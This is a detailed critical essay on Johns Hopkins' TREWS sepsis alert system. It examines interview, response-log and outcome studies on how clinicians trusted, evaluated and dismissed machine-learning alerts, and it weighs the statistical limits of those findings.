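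The researchers analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which derives themes from what people say instead of from a hypothesis fixed in advance. Three coders read every transcript, labelled passages and grouped the labels. The group "Trust in AI", for instance, included separate labels for trust based on experience and trust based on colleagues' recommendations. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and, as is common with this method, did not measure how often they had agreed independently. The team stopped interviewing when new conversations produced no new themes.

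Interviews are useful for discovering what kinds of reasons clinicians have, but they don't reliably show how common each one is. Henry and colleagues mostly write "most", "many" or "several", so readers can't tell whether six people held a view or sixteen. Nobody outside the team can count, because the transcripts are private to protect the interviewees' identities. Henry and colleagues call their conclusions provisional theories that need testing.

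The selection of interviewees matters even more for the question of explanations. Interviewees needed six months' experience with TREWS, so the sample may lack physicians who soon gave up on the alert page because they found it baffling. It also includes no ward nurses, although the wards were using TREWS by then. All the interviewees worked at one non-teaching hospital, where the developers had given staff unusual personal attention.

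The interviewers knew the system well, and some interviewees may have been polite about it. But politeness would tend to inflate praise for every feature, including the stars, so it doesn't easily explain the lukewarm finding about them. A commercial interest could encourage such a finding, since a company selling a complicated model benefits if doctors don't mind its complexity. The authors said the result surprised them, which is somewhat reassuring.

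### Little time, or little need?

The paper gives two reasons why the stars mattered so little. Competing demands limited clinicians' ability to explore "advanced features" such as feature importance, and clinicians did not think understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. A quicker display might have helped if time was the obstacle, but not if clinicians had no use for the information.

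The evidence for the second account is more direct. One physician said it would be "more than enough" for clinicians to understand that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that did data mining. Some interviewees wanted to learn more about the model, but out of curiosity, not because they expected to treat patients differently.

The finding about time appears in the paper's discussion, alongside a similar result from earlier research on primary care providers, but without any quotation about the stars. It is plausible for an emergency department, although the stars were already a simplified display and spotting one takes only a second or two. If clinicians and nurses still found the stars too time-consuming, they probably spent the time working out what a star implied about the patient.

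Henry and colleagues call for research on how to communicate feature importance more efficiently to busy clinicians, but they also suggest that hospitals can build much of the necessary trust away from the bedside.

### How clinicians thought TREWS worked

None of the interviewees fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS. They generally called it more "sophisticated" than older alerts, but most could not say how its method differed. Many attributed the improvement entirely to the number of measurements it considered, and tended to miss that TREWS had learned from past patients how to combine those measurements. Others thought it only checked whether values had passed fixed limits, as the old pop-up did.

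According to Henry and colleagues, this limited understanding was not a substantial barrier to use. That seems right, since clinicians did use the system, but people can use a display often and still misread it. A physician who believes the system uses fixed limits may mistake a star beside a normal value for a software fault, when the star could be correctly marking a value that changed the score. The researchers did not test whether clinicians interpreted the stars correctly.

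Some clinicians may have seen no need to understand the model's logic because they wrongly thought they already knew it. If they believed that TREWS checks each value against a limit, a high creatinine would seem to fully explain an alert. The paper does not report whether the clinicians who held this belief were the same ones who saw no need to understand more.

Clinicians told the interviewers that they had come to understand the system better by watching how it behaved in different situations and with different types of patient. Doctors learn when to suspect a false laboratory result in much the same way, without knowing the chemistry of the test. But this kind of learning depends on finding out what happened to the patient afterward, which hospital work often prevents. An emergency physician who dismisses an alert may never hear that the patient developed sepsis on a ward two days later.

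### What they relied on instead

Physicians put most weight on seeing the patient. They valued being able to check an alert against what they could observe, which was easier because TREWS waited for signs of organ dysfunction before alerting. They also thought they could learn things at the bedside that were not in any record. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". For example, a patient's grey skin or laboured speech may worry a doctor well before anyone records it.

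Many clinicians also said they used TREWS because a colleague or head of department had endorsed it, or because they had seen descriptions of how the project team developed and validated it. Relying on a colleague makes sense if the colleague has looked into the system, but the endorsement is weaker evidence if the colleague was relying on someone else. The project team had also recruited local champions to spread confidence in the system.

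One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and validate the model, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own. That question is worth asking of any prediction model. David Bates, an internal medicine chief at Brigham and Women's Hospital, gave a cautionary example in Undark's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*, a magazine article on the TREWS studies. The Epic Sepsis Model had promising results at the couple of hospitals where its makers developed it, but missed most sepsis patients after hundreds of other hospitals had adopted it. Stars could not have alerted doctors to this problem, because they would look the same even if the score were badly wrong for a hospital's patients.

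Clinicians who had contact with the developers could ask them such questions. One interviewee wanted to understand the motivation behind a tool because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". This concern extends beyond statistics to the decisions someone made about how many false alarms were tolerable and how long an alert should wait. A clinician who acts on the alert relies on those decisions.

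These clinicians wanted explanations, but mostly of the system as a whole, and before a sick patient was waiting. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend good training, conversations with experienced users, sharing the relevant studies, and technical support, perhaps from a dedicated "navigator". These measures take staff time, so they are harder to copy than a column of stars. A hospital that buys a finished product also can't count on the developers coming to its staff meetings.

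### How physicians and nurses used the alerts

Physicians generally responded to alerts and considered them in their diagnoses, but insisted that the decision remained theirs. They said an alert could "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis" but distinguished this from "swaying" them. When they disagreed with TREWS, they said they followed their own judgment.

Prompting a doctor is harder to separate from swaying one than the physicians suggested. If an alert leads a doctor to consider sepsis and order an unplanned blood test, it has influenced the patient's care, even if the doctor interprets the result independently. Still, the physicians' attitude helps explain why few felt threatened. Henry and colleagues conclude that clinicians saw TREWS as a partner that directed their attention, and did not believe it could match their judgment.

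Physicians and nurses described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that could draw their attention to a case or detect a change in a patient's condition. They said they felt "bombarded with clinical information", and one physician valued anything that reduced the mental load. The system also reminded them of time-sensitive steps and helped teams coordinate.

In the emergency department, physicians and nurses used alerts to help decide which patients to see next. A nurse said that staff tried to get flagged patients "in front of a provider a little bit quicker", or to start some of the work at triage, the initial sorting of patients by urgency. To prioritize patients, a triage nurse needs to know which of them TREWS has flagged, and can see this at a glance from the icon. The reasons for the alert become more useful later, when someone has to decide whether it is right.

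Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the nonprofit Sepsis Alliance and had no part in developing TREWS, saw more value in the list. She told Scientific American that the reminder would come with the reasons for concern, and the magazine said this combination helps clinicians decide which patients to check first. Her view is reasonable, but she was describing how the page should help. In the passages that Henry and colleagues published, the interviewees, who had used the page, mentioned setting priorities but did not credit the list.

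Nurses' views of the stars are less clear. The paper reports its findings about understanding the model for clinicians in general, and it identifies the speaker as a nurse for only one quotation, the one about triage. Nurses take many of the measurements themselves, so they are well placed to recheck a suspicious one. But they could not confirm or dismiss an alert, so they might have had less reason to study the factors behind it. Even if the paper reported nurses' answers separately, seven interviews, none with a ward nurse, would be weak evidence for whether nurses used the list to recheck measurements or paid it little attention.

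### Whether clinicians could do without explanations

The interviews do not support dropping the explanations and showing only the alert, mainly because Henry and colleagues defined interpretability as understanding the calculations that led to a particular patient's recommendation. Mrs. Hale's physician may not care how the model weighed her creatinine but still need to know that it is twice her usual level.

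The TREWS page put the stars and the patient's values in one list, so a clinician could ignore the stars and still see the values. Without the list, the physician would have to look them up elsewhere in the chart. Suchi Saria, who heads the company selling TREWS, told Undark that a provider might need 20 to 40 minutes to go through all the data the system scans. Few doctors would read everything before examining a patient, but even a short search is a nuisance on a busy shift.

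One TREWS user quoted in Undark likewise said that seeing "all of the factors that are playing a role in the decision" helped them trust the system, and added, "I don't think my understanding has to go beyond that." That remark alone can't support Undark's broader claim that providers trusted TREWS largely because they could see the measurements. The quotation does not appear in the text of the interview paper, and Undark does not say where it came from. In the paper's own analysis, experience, endorsement and validation played a much larger part in providers' trust.

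The TREWS team had been more hopeful about the display a year earlier, when Henry and colleagues suggested in the response-log preprint that giving the context of an alert, so that it did not look like a "black box", may have improved adoption. They could still be right, because the display could have helped without being a *primary* driver. Some clinicians elsewhere were also less indifferent to explanations. Schwartz et al (2022) found that understandability and accuracy both mattered for trust in software that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, and the clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to know which factors went into the predictions.

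Two experts Undark consulted disagreed about whether a useful system needs to be understood. James Adams, who chairs emergency medicine at Northwestern University, pointed out that doctors don't always know how drugs work. Lithium is effective for bipolar disorder, for example, though nobody really understands why. Fei Wang, who researches health informatics at Cornell, thought this conclusion was dangerous and asked how anyone could be confident that an algorithm was accurate without seeing inside it.

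Adams's comparison to lithium fits what the TREWS interviewees said, because doctors trust the drug based on studies and experience. Researchers can partly answer Wang's question by comparing alerts with what happened to patients, which measures accuracy whether or not they understand the model. His worry matters more when a hospital wants to know if the alerts will stay accurate as its patients and record-keeping change. But a bedside list of contributing factors would do little to settle that, so the argument is more about how experts should inspect models than about what physicians need while treating patients.

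Interviews are also limited because people are not always good judges of what influences them. Henry and colleagues gave this as a reason for studying response logs, noting in the preprint that providers' impressions of a tool can differ from how they use it, a caution that also applies to the team's own interviews.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a sepsis AI system other than TREWS. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients described on a computer. In some cases the doctors saw doses suggested by an AI, either alone or with a simple feature-importance explanation. Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations poorly, at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their individual ratings did not correlate with how closely they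 had followed the explained suggestions.

Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation is don't show how much they look at it, either. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen showed an AI's suggested doses along with four kinds of explanation, one of them feature importance. The physicians liked the explanations better than the doctors in the earlier experiment had, rating them 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings didn't correlate with how often they looked at any of the four kinds. With only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

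Neither experiment involved TREWS, and choosing a dose is different from answering an alert, but the experiments are still a good reason not to treat the interviewees' statements as a record of their behaviour. A physician who said the model's logic made no difference may have glanced at the stars every day and sometimes checked a value because of them, and another who praised the list's transparency may hardly have read it. Researchers would have had to observe people using the page to find out.

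### Fears of over-reliance and enforced treatment

The interviewees were generally enthusiastic about machine learning in medicine, but several worried about its effect on their colleagues. One thought that many people would "default to having a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing", and said they had seen it happen. Clinicians who stopped assessing patients themselves could gradually lose the skill, which would make it harder for them to notice when the software was wrong.

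This fear seems to conflict with the physicians' confidence that alerts did not sway them. Both groups could be right if some clinicians relied too much on the alerts but the confident physicians did not. Over-reliance may also be easier to notice in a colleague than in oneself, which is another reason to be careful with self-reports.

Saria told Undark that her team very much wanted frontline providers to disagree with TREWS, because they are the ones who can see the patient. In principle, an explanation should help them do so by exposing a weak reason for an alert. But in the eye-tracking experiment, physicians apparently noticed when something was wrong with the AI's suggested dose without turning much to the explanations to find out why. Deliberately unsafe suggestions drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on something) to the screen, against 704 for safe ones,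 and almost all of the increase went to the suggestion itself. The explanations got an average of 94 fixations each in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that Nagendran and colleagues could not distinguish from chance in so small a sample.

Several TREWS interviewees also feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, even when the bedside clinician disagreed. They thought this could lead to over-treatment and harm, especially when an alert came before anyone could see signs of sepsis. The concern had some basis in their work, given SEP-1 and the standard treatment package that came with confirming an alert.

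Letting physicians dismiss an alert protects patients only if physicians can do so without risk to themselves. If an inspector treated every dismissed alert as a lapse, physicians would be safer confirming the alert and giving antibiotics, even when the evidence was unconvincing. They might then care more than these interviewees did about why an alert had fired, because they would have to justify disagreeing with it.

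## Which alerts were confirmed or dismissed, and how units differed

Providers dismissed 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, which suggests that they felt free to disagree with the system. Several clinicians at the first hospital had feared that software like this might dictate treatment. The evidence comes from the response-log study, which Henry and colleagues posted as a preprint in July 2021, before peer review. A year later, the interview paper by Henry and colleagues repeats the main counts but not the detailed analysis of who answered promptly and which alerts they dismissed, so that analysis warrants more caution.

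### How many alerts got an answer

TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 encounters, and providers evaluated 28,243 of them (89%). They evaluated 73% within three hours and more than half within one hour. The table also shows how often they confirmed sepsis, across all alerts and for patients who received the retrospective sepsis label.

| Time since the alert | All alerts: evaluated | All alerts: confirmed, of those evaluated | Sepsis-labelled patients: evaluated | Sepsis-labelled patients: confirmed, of those evaluated |
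|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 53% | 37% | 54% | 73% |
| Within 3 hours | 73% | 37% | 74% | 73% |
| Within 6 hours | 79% | 37% | 81% | 72% |
| At any time | 89% | 38% | 95% | 71% |

These rates are high for a hospital alert, especially one that providers could ignore. Henry and colleagues report that earlier studies of decision-support tools generally found clinicians responding to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The comparison is loose because those tools did different jobs and fitted into clinical work differently, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain entirely.

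The 89% figure, however, includes 3,223 evaluations that providers entered more than six hours after the alert. Some of these may record decisions that providers had made and acted on much earlier, but an alert that nobody considers for six hours has failed in its main purpose, which is to speed up treatment. The 73% answered within three hours is therefore the more useful figure, and it is still well above the usual range.

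Providers responded only slightly faster when the patient had sepsis. They evaluated 74% of alerts on sepsis-labelled patients within three hours, compared with 72% of other alerts. The gap later widened, and they eventually evaluated 95% of alerts on labelled patients and 88% of the rest. Patients with sepsis probably stay in hospital longer, which gives staff more time to evaluate the alert. Providers may also have left some obviously mistaken alerts unanswered.

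Providers were slightly less likely to confirm alerts they evaluated later, although the cumulative confirmation rate stays almost constant over time. For sepsis-labelled patients, they confirmed 73% of the alerts they evaluated within three hours and 65% of those they evaluated after that. Patients who have improved after a few hours of treatment may no longer look septic to the provider evaluating the alert.

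### How far the answers matched the sepsis label

Providers' answers agreed with the retrospective label much more often than expected by chance. Henry and colleagues give the number of confirmations for all patients and for those with the label, and the difference is the number for patients without it.

| | Confirmed | Dismissed | Total evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | 2,215 (29%) | 7,603 |
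| Not labelled as sepsis | 5,256 (25%) | 15,384 (75%) | 20,640 |
| All evaluated alerts | 10,644 (38%) | 17,599 (62%) | 28,243 |

Providers were nearly three times as likely to confirm an alert if the patient had the label. The table also shows how much information a provider's evaluation added to the alert. Patients with the label accounted for 27% of all evaluated alerts, 51% of those that providers confirmed, and 13% of those they dismissed.

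Overall, providers' answers matched the label 74% of the time. That is little better than dismissing every alert, which would have matched it 73% of the time because most alerts were on patients without the label.

The system's sensitivity was 82%, but out of every 100 encounters with the sepsis label, providers evaluated an alert in 78, confirmed it in 55, and confirmed it within three hours, as intended, in only 44. Some of the other patients were already on antibiotics when the alert appeared, so the lack of a prompt confirmation did not harm them.

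The sepsis label depends partly on what clinicians ordered, so none of this independently proves that the providers or the alerts were right. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019) developed the label in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* by adapting a definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC definition requires signs of organ dysfunction and a presumed serious infection, identified by a blood culture order and about four days of antibiotics. The adapted version is also meant to discount organ problems explained by another illness.

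Suppose two patients have the same cough, hazy chest X-ray and failing kidneys. One physician confirms the alert and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Another attributes these signs to heart failure, dismisses the alert and orders neither. The first patient will therefore probably get the sepsis label, and the second probably won't. Each physician's response then matches the patient's label, even though one physician must be wrong.

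According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, two of the CDC definition's criteria for organ dysfunction, those for circulation and breathing, also depend on the treatment a patient receives. This biases the definition towards patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment. The TREWS researchers' adaptation may have some of the same bias.

Orders are also an imperfect sign of what a doctor believes. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* examined thousands of assessments of critically ill patients. Among assessments that put the patient in neither the sepsis nor the SIRS category, 12% still recorded antimicrobial treatment and 18% recorded a blood culture order. Doctors often treat or test for infection as a precaution, and a TREWS provider who did this after correctly dismissing sepsis could be counted in the table as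 having missed a case.

Because the label depends on orders, it agrees with providers too often. Ordinary mistakes in the label have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect was larger in the TREWS data.

In the 2019 study by Henry and colleagues, physicians reviewed cases that the label had picked out and confirmed sepsis in 79%. If the same rate held among the 7,603 evaluated alerts on labelled patients, reviewers would have judged that about 1,600 of those patients did not have sepsis. At the extreme, if providers dismissed all 1,600 of those alerts, most of the 2,215 apparent misses would have been correct dismissals. The real number of correct dismissals is probably lower, but it could still be large. A dismissal that was right at the time can also look wrong later, because the label covers the whole encounter, including any infection the patient catches afterwards.

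The 5,256 confirmations without a label have received less attention, though they make up almost half of all confirmations. Many may have been sensible at the time, since a physician who suspects an infection has to act before the culture results come back. But they may also include patients who received antibiotics they didn't need. Henry and colleagues say they had no measure of over-prescription and leave the question to future work. That is a serious gap in a study of an alert that encourages treatment, and the confirmation rate doesn't measure over-prescription either.

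### Which patients the regressions covered

Henry and colleagues used regression to find out what influenced providers' answers. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others steady. They tested 13 factors, which they chose with advice from emergency, intensive care and ward clinicians who used the system. They analysed which alerts providers evaluated within three hours and, separately, which alerts providers dismissed even though the patient was later labelled as having sepsis.

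Both analyses covered far fewer patients than the headline counts.

| Group | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Flagged by TREWS and labelled as sepsis | 8,033 |
| No antibiotic order before the alert, and antibiotics given within 24 hours after it | 3,775 |
| Of these, evaluated within three hours | 3,035 |
| Of these, with a substantial course of antibiotics | 2,463 |
| Of these, dismissed | 712 |

The researchers left out patients who already had an antibiotic order, because the alert could hardly have sped up their treatment, and patients whose alert came before they had a bed in the emergency department. For the analysis of dismissals, they required at least four consecutive days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until the patient died in the hospital or left for a hospice or another acute care hospital. The four-day requirement makes the label more reliable, because doctors rarely continue antibiotics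 that long if they have ruled out an infection.

The 24-hour rule is harder to accept because it left out the dismissals most likely to have done harm. It was meant to ensure that the antibiotics were related to the alert, but if a provider dismissed an alert and the patient got no antibiotics within a day, the rule excluded that patient. The 712 patients with dismissed alerts who remained in the analysis all got antibiotics within a day, so someone had decided to treat them for an infection, perhaps without calling it sepsis.

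Providers dismissed 29% of the alerts in this group, compared with 27% of all the alerts on sepsis-labelled patients that they evaluated within three hours. The rate was no lower in this group, likely because the researchers had removed patients already on antibiotics, whose alerts must have been among the easiest to confirm. That would offset any reduction from the four-day rule, which might be expected to remove doubtful cases.

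A more basic limit is that both regressions cover only patients with the sepsis label, so they contain no false alarms. A provider who confirmed every alert without thinking would make no errors in the dismissal analysis.

### Who answered within three hours

In the regression group, providers evaluated 80% of alerts within three hours. The table gives adjusted risk ratios for evaluation within three hours and for dismissal. A ratio of 1.22 means the outcome was 22% more likely when the factor was present, other things being equal, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

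| Factor | Evaluation within three hours | Dismissal of a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department provider | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Provider evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| High acute severity | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Key sepsis symptoms missing | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
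| Alternative diagnosis | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) | 1.11 (0.97–1.32) |
| Chronic condition that makes extra fluid risky | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 1.08 (0.97–1.22) |
| Many chronic illnesses | 1.02 (0.97–1.08) | 0.90 (0.75–1.05) |
| Many recent alerts in the unit | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many new admissions to the unit | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Alert between 7am and 3pm | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
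| Alert between 3pm and 11pm | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert between 11pm and 7am | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |

The factors most strongly linked to a prompt answer were the provider working in the emergency department and having recently evaluated another alert, each with a ratio of 1.22. Because most alerts got a prompt answer anyway, a ratio of this size can mean a large drop in the number that didn't. If ward providers answered 70 out of 100 alerts promptly, a ratio of 1.22 would mean about 85 in the emergency department, which would halve the number without a prompt answer from 30 to 15.

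The association with recent experience has two possible explanations. A physician who evaluated an alert last week may have found it useful, or may at least know where to click. But providers who habitually answer alerts are also more likely to have answered one in the past month, so the ratio would look much the same if nobody had learned anything and some providers simply liked the system better from the start. Henry and colleagues mention both possibilities. One way to separate them would be to follow individual providers from their first alert onwards and see whether each one became more responsive.

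Clinicians were slightly less likely to answer alerts promptly when their unit had a heavy alert load (ratio 0.94). At a typical rate of 80 prompt answers per 100 alerts, that is about five fewer. The researchers counted a unit's load as heavy if it had at least three alerts in the past 24 hours and more than its own median, so a heavy load could be as few as three alerts. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but so could having many sick patients, who trigger more alerts and keep staff away from the computer. The number of new admissions had no clear link with prompt answers, which is weak evidence against the idea that staff were just too busy.

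Most patient characteristics made no detectable difference to whether providers responded promptly. Providers were a little more likely to do so if the patient was over 70, but no less likely if the usual symptoms of sepsis were missing. Henry and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that providers will engage with an alert even when the case isn't obvious. Providers may instead have opened the alert as soon as they saw the icon, before they knew much about the patient. That would still be good for the system, but it wouldn't show that providers trust its alerts in difficult cases.

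The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers calculated them by repeating the analysis on 100 random resamples of their data and measuring how much the results varied. Answers from the same provider are less independent than this method assumes, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for that. Providers entered 14 evaluations each on average, and some must have entered many more. The number of resamples is also small, since each end of a 95% interval then depends on the two or three most extreme results.

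The list of factors in the regression doesn't include the hospital. If one hospital had both a busier emergency department and better training, the regression could attribute the effect of the training to the department. The preprint's main text doesn't give response rates for individual hospitals, so readers can't check this.

### Which sepsis alerts providers dismissed

The patient's condition mattered much more when providers decided whether an alert was right. They were 28% more likely to dismiss an alert on a sepsis patient when key symptoms were missing. The researchers counted key symptoms as missing if the record showed no more than one of three signs before the alert: raised lactate, an abnormal white blood cell count and an abnormal temperature. A patient with a high fever but normal blood results would therefore be counted as missing key symptoms. Lactate that nobody had measured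 presumably counted as not raised.

An alert could be most valuable for patients who lack the usual signs of sepsis, although it is also reasonable to doubt the diagnosis in these patients. A physician rarely needs an alert to suspect sepsis in someone with a fever, a high white cell count and a high lactate. If providers accept alerts mainly when they would have diagnosed sepsis themselves, the alerts can help them make the diagnosis sooner but will seldom change it.

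The link with missing symptoms appeared only after adjustment. The unadjusted ratio was 1.01, or no difference. Patients without the usual symptoms were probably less ill in other ways, and providers dismissed fewer alerts on less severely ill patients, so the two effects would have cancelled out in the raw figures. That explanation is reasonable, but the result is less secure because it depends so heavily on the adjustment.

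The effect of severity is more robust. Providers were 46% more likely to dismiss a sepsis alert when the patient's general severity score was above the median. For example, if they dismissed 24 out of 100 alerts on less severely ill patients, they would dismiss 35 out of 100 on sicker ones. This seems odd at first, because the sickest patients have the least time to spare and one would hope their alerts were dismissed less often.

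Henry and colleagues suggest that other acute conditions can mask sepsis, as heart failure could have done for the fictional Mrs. Hale. They tested three alternative diagnoses (heart attack, stroke and acute respiratory failure) and found no clear link with dismissal after adjustment. But the severity score might reflect many other complications besides these three.

Providers were 31% less likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was over 70. The clinicians advising the researchers may have expected this, because older patients can deteriorate quickly and a doctor might want more certainty before ruling sepsis out. Younger patients with sepsis could be harmed if a doctor dismisses their alerts because they seem too healthy to have it.

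The contributing-factor display might have helped here. A physician about to dismiss an alert because the patient had no fever could have looked at the starred measurements to see what had raised the score. The logs that Henry and colleagues analysed don't show whether anyone did.

Providers in the emergency department were less than half as likely as inpatient providers to dismiss a sepsis alert (ratio 0.47). Providers who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were about a third less likely to dismiss one than those who hadn't. The regression can't show whether these groups were better at recognizing sepsis or just readier to confirm any alert, including false ones. Distinguishing the two would require data on how often each group confirmed alerts for the 20,640 patients without the label.

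The results for time of day don't quite make sense. The adjusted ratios for dismissal were 1.12 for the day shift, 1.20 for the evening and 1.19 for the night, but these shifts cover all 24 hours, and dismissal can't be more common than usual on all of them. The preprint doesn't say what each shift was compared with. The unadjusted ratios fell on both sides of 1 (0.87, 1.04 and 1.15), as one would expect if each shift were compared with the rest of the day.

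The regression may have included all three shifts at once, leaving no baseline. If so, the individual ratios mean little, but the differences between them are still roughly informative. Dismissal would then have been 6% or 7% more likely in the evening and at night than during the day, a small difference with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

Henry and colleagues point out that emergency departments fill up during the day and stay crowded until two or three in the morning, which could tempt clinicians to dismiss alerts quickly. Their measure of new admissions was not associated with dismissal, but it counted only the previous three hours, so it could miss a department that was already full. The idea is believable, but these numbers are a weak basis for their suggestion of extra support teams at peak hours.

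### Why emergency departments and wards differed

Emergency providers answered more alerts promptly than providers in other units and dismissed fewer alerts on sepsis patients. Henry and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference in prompt answers but do not test them against each other. The difference in dismissals provides a partial test, because some of the reasons could explain only one of the two differences.

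The emergency department's heavier use of the record software could easily explain why its providers answered alerts promptly. But a provider has to see an alert and open the page before dismissing it, so something else must have made ward providers more likely to disagree with the alerts.

Greater exposure to the system could explain why emergency providers were more likely to answer alerts promptly and less likely to dismiss them. Most patients' first alert came in the emergency department, so its staff had more practice with the system. At the first hospital, they also started using it about four months earlier, according to the interview paper by Henry and colleagues. The regression adjusted for recent experience along with the other factors. Emergency providers were 35% more likely to answer promptly before adjustment and 22% more likely after it. For dismissal, the ratio moved from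 0.39 to 0.47. Experience and the other factors together explained some of the gap, but most of the difference in dismissals remained.

Differences in how often providers evaluated alerts may still explain part of the remaining difference between units. The researchers recorded only whether a provider had evaluated any alert in the past 30 days, so an emergency physician who evaluates alerts every shift and a ward physician who evaluated one three weeks ago would both count as experienced.

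Uncertainty about new patients seems to me the most convincing explanation of the dismissals.

An emergency physician often meets a patient for the first time with little history and no test results, so has few grounds for ruling out sepsis. A ward physician may have known the patient for days and have an explanation for each abnormal result. That knowledge often makes a dismissal correct, but it can also lead the physician to mistake signs of a new infection for effects of a known condition.

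The sepsis label may also be less reliable on the wards, which would make ward providers look worse than they were. Inpatients often have organ problems from other causes and receive antibiotics for infections that never become sepsis. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, a study of UK critical care units that used antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of infection, warns that prescribing may vary with a unit's policies and the individual clinician. If prescribing differed in this way between wards and emergency departments at Johns Hopkins, the label would have meant slightly different things in each.

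Sepsis protocols could also have made emergency providers more willing to confirm alerts. The government's SEP-1 measure puts particular pressure on them because many patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* approximated the patients whom SEP-1 directly targets by looking for signs of sepsis within 24 hours of arrival. Confirming a TREWS alert was tied to the standard treatment package, so it suited a department already working to the protocol. But a protocol encourages doctors to treat doubtful cases as well as clear ones. If the protocol was the main reason, emergency providers should also have confirmed more false alarms, and Henry and colleagues do not report whether they did.

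Workload is the least persuasive of the proposed reasons. Henry and colleagues cite earlier research in which busier people relied more on automated tools, and suggest that this could explain why emergency staff used TREWS more. They also suggest that heavy workloads made providers dismiss alerts in the evening. Both could be true, since a busy person might welcome help noticing sick patients and still resent the paperwork. But if workload can explain both greater use and more dismissals, it isn't a very useful explanation without a better measure of how busy people were. The one measure of new admissions showed no link with either confirming or dismissing alerts.

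The regression also treats medical and surgical inpatient providers as one group, because there were too few inpatient alerts to separate them. Surgery itself can cause a fever and a raised white cell count, so surgeons might have good reason to dismiss more alerts than medical providers do. A single figure for all inpatient providers would hide that difference.

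## Treatment and survival after an alert was confirmed

Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner, and fewer of them died, when a provider confirmed their TREWS alert within three hours. But providers chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have been quickest to confirm alerts for patients they were about to treat anyway. The TREWS researchers and outside critics have publicly debated how much of the difference in deaths was due to the alert.

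### Time to antibiotics

Henry and colleagues studied antibiotic timing in the 3,775 sepsis patients from their regression analysis, none of whom had an antibiotic order before the alert. They compared median waiting times, which a few very long waits hardly affect, and adjusted for the same patient, provider and unit factors as before. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Reduction in median wait, unadjusted | Reduction in median wait, adjusted |
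|---|---|---|
| Alert evaluated within three hours, against not | 1.28 hours (1.02–1.50) | 1.12 hours (0.87–1.30) |
| Alert confirmed within three hours, against not | 1.90 hours (1.74–2.02) | 1.85 hours (1.66–2.00) |

The 1.85-hour figure in the preprint's abstract partly reflects a difference of opinion between providers about whether the patient had sepsis. Those who confirmed an alert believed the patient did, so they would have ordered antibiotics sooner than those who dismissed one even if TREWS had influenced neither group. The 1.12-hour figure is less open to this objection because the evaluated group includes dismissals as well as confirmations. Still, a provider who answers an alert is already at a computer and thinking about that patient, which would also tend to speed up an order.

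The wait for treatment runs from the alert to the antibiotics, so a physician can decide to treat before confirming the alert. Suppose a physician orders antibiotics ten minutes after an alert without having noticed the icon, then confirms the alert an hour later while finishing the notes. The patient would count as having a timely confirmation and a very short wait, although the alert did not affect the treatment.

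Adjustment hardly changed the 1.90 hours, but it did not account for whether anyone had ordered blood cultures or other sepsis tests before the alert. Those orders are among the best available signs that a doctor was already worried, so the small change does not show that confounding was slight.

The preprint is also unclear about what the researchers timed. The results refer to the first antibiotic order, but the methods refer to the first administration, which may come well after the order. The results give only the difference between the medians, so readers can't tell whether prompt confirmation was associated with a wait of one hour instead of three, or three instead of five.

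### Deaths, organ failure and length of stay

The patient-outcome study, which Roy Adams led and Nature Medicine published in 2022, covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Providers confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and 14.6% of those patients died in hospital. Of the other 2,657 patients, 19.2% died in hospital.

The researchers then adjusted for differences between the groups in demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and severity of illness. This reduced the difference in mortality to 3.3 percentage points. If prompt confirmation caused all of that difference, it would prevent one death for about every 30 patients.

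The study's abstract gives the relative reduction in deaths as 18.7% after adjustment, but its results table gives 18.18%. The difference is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and both figures are close to the "18%" that news reports usually quote.

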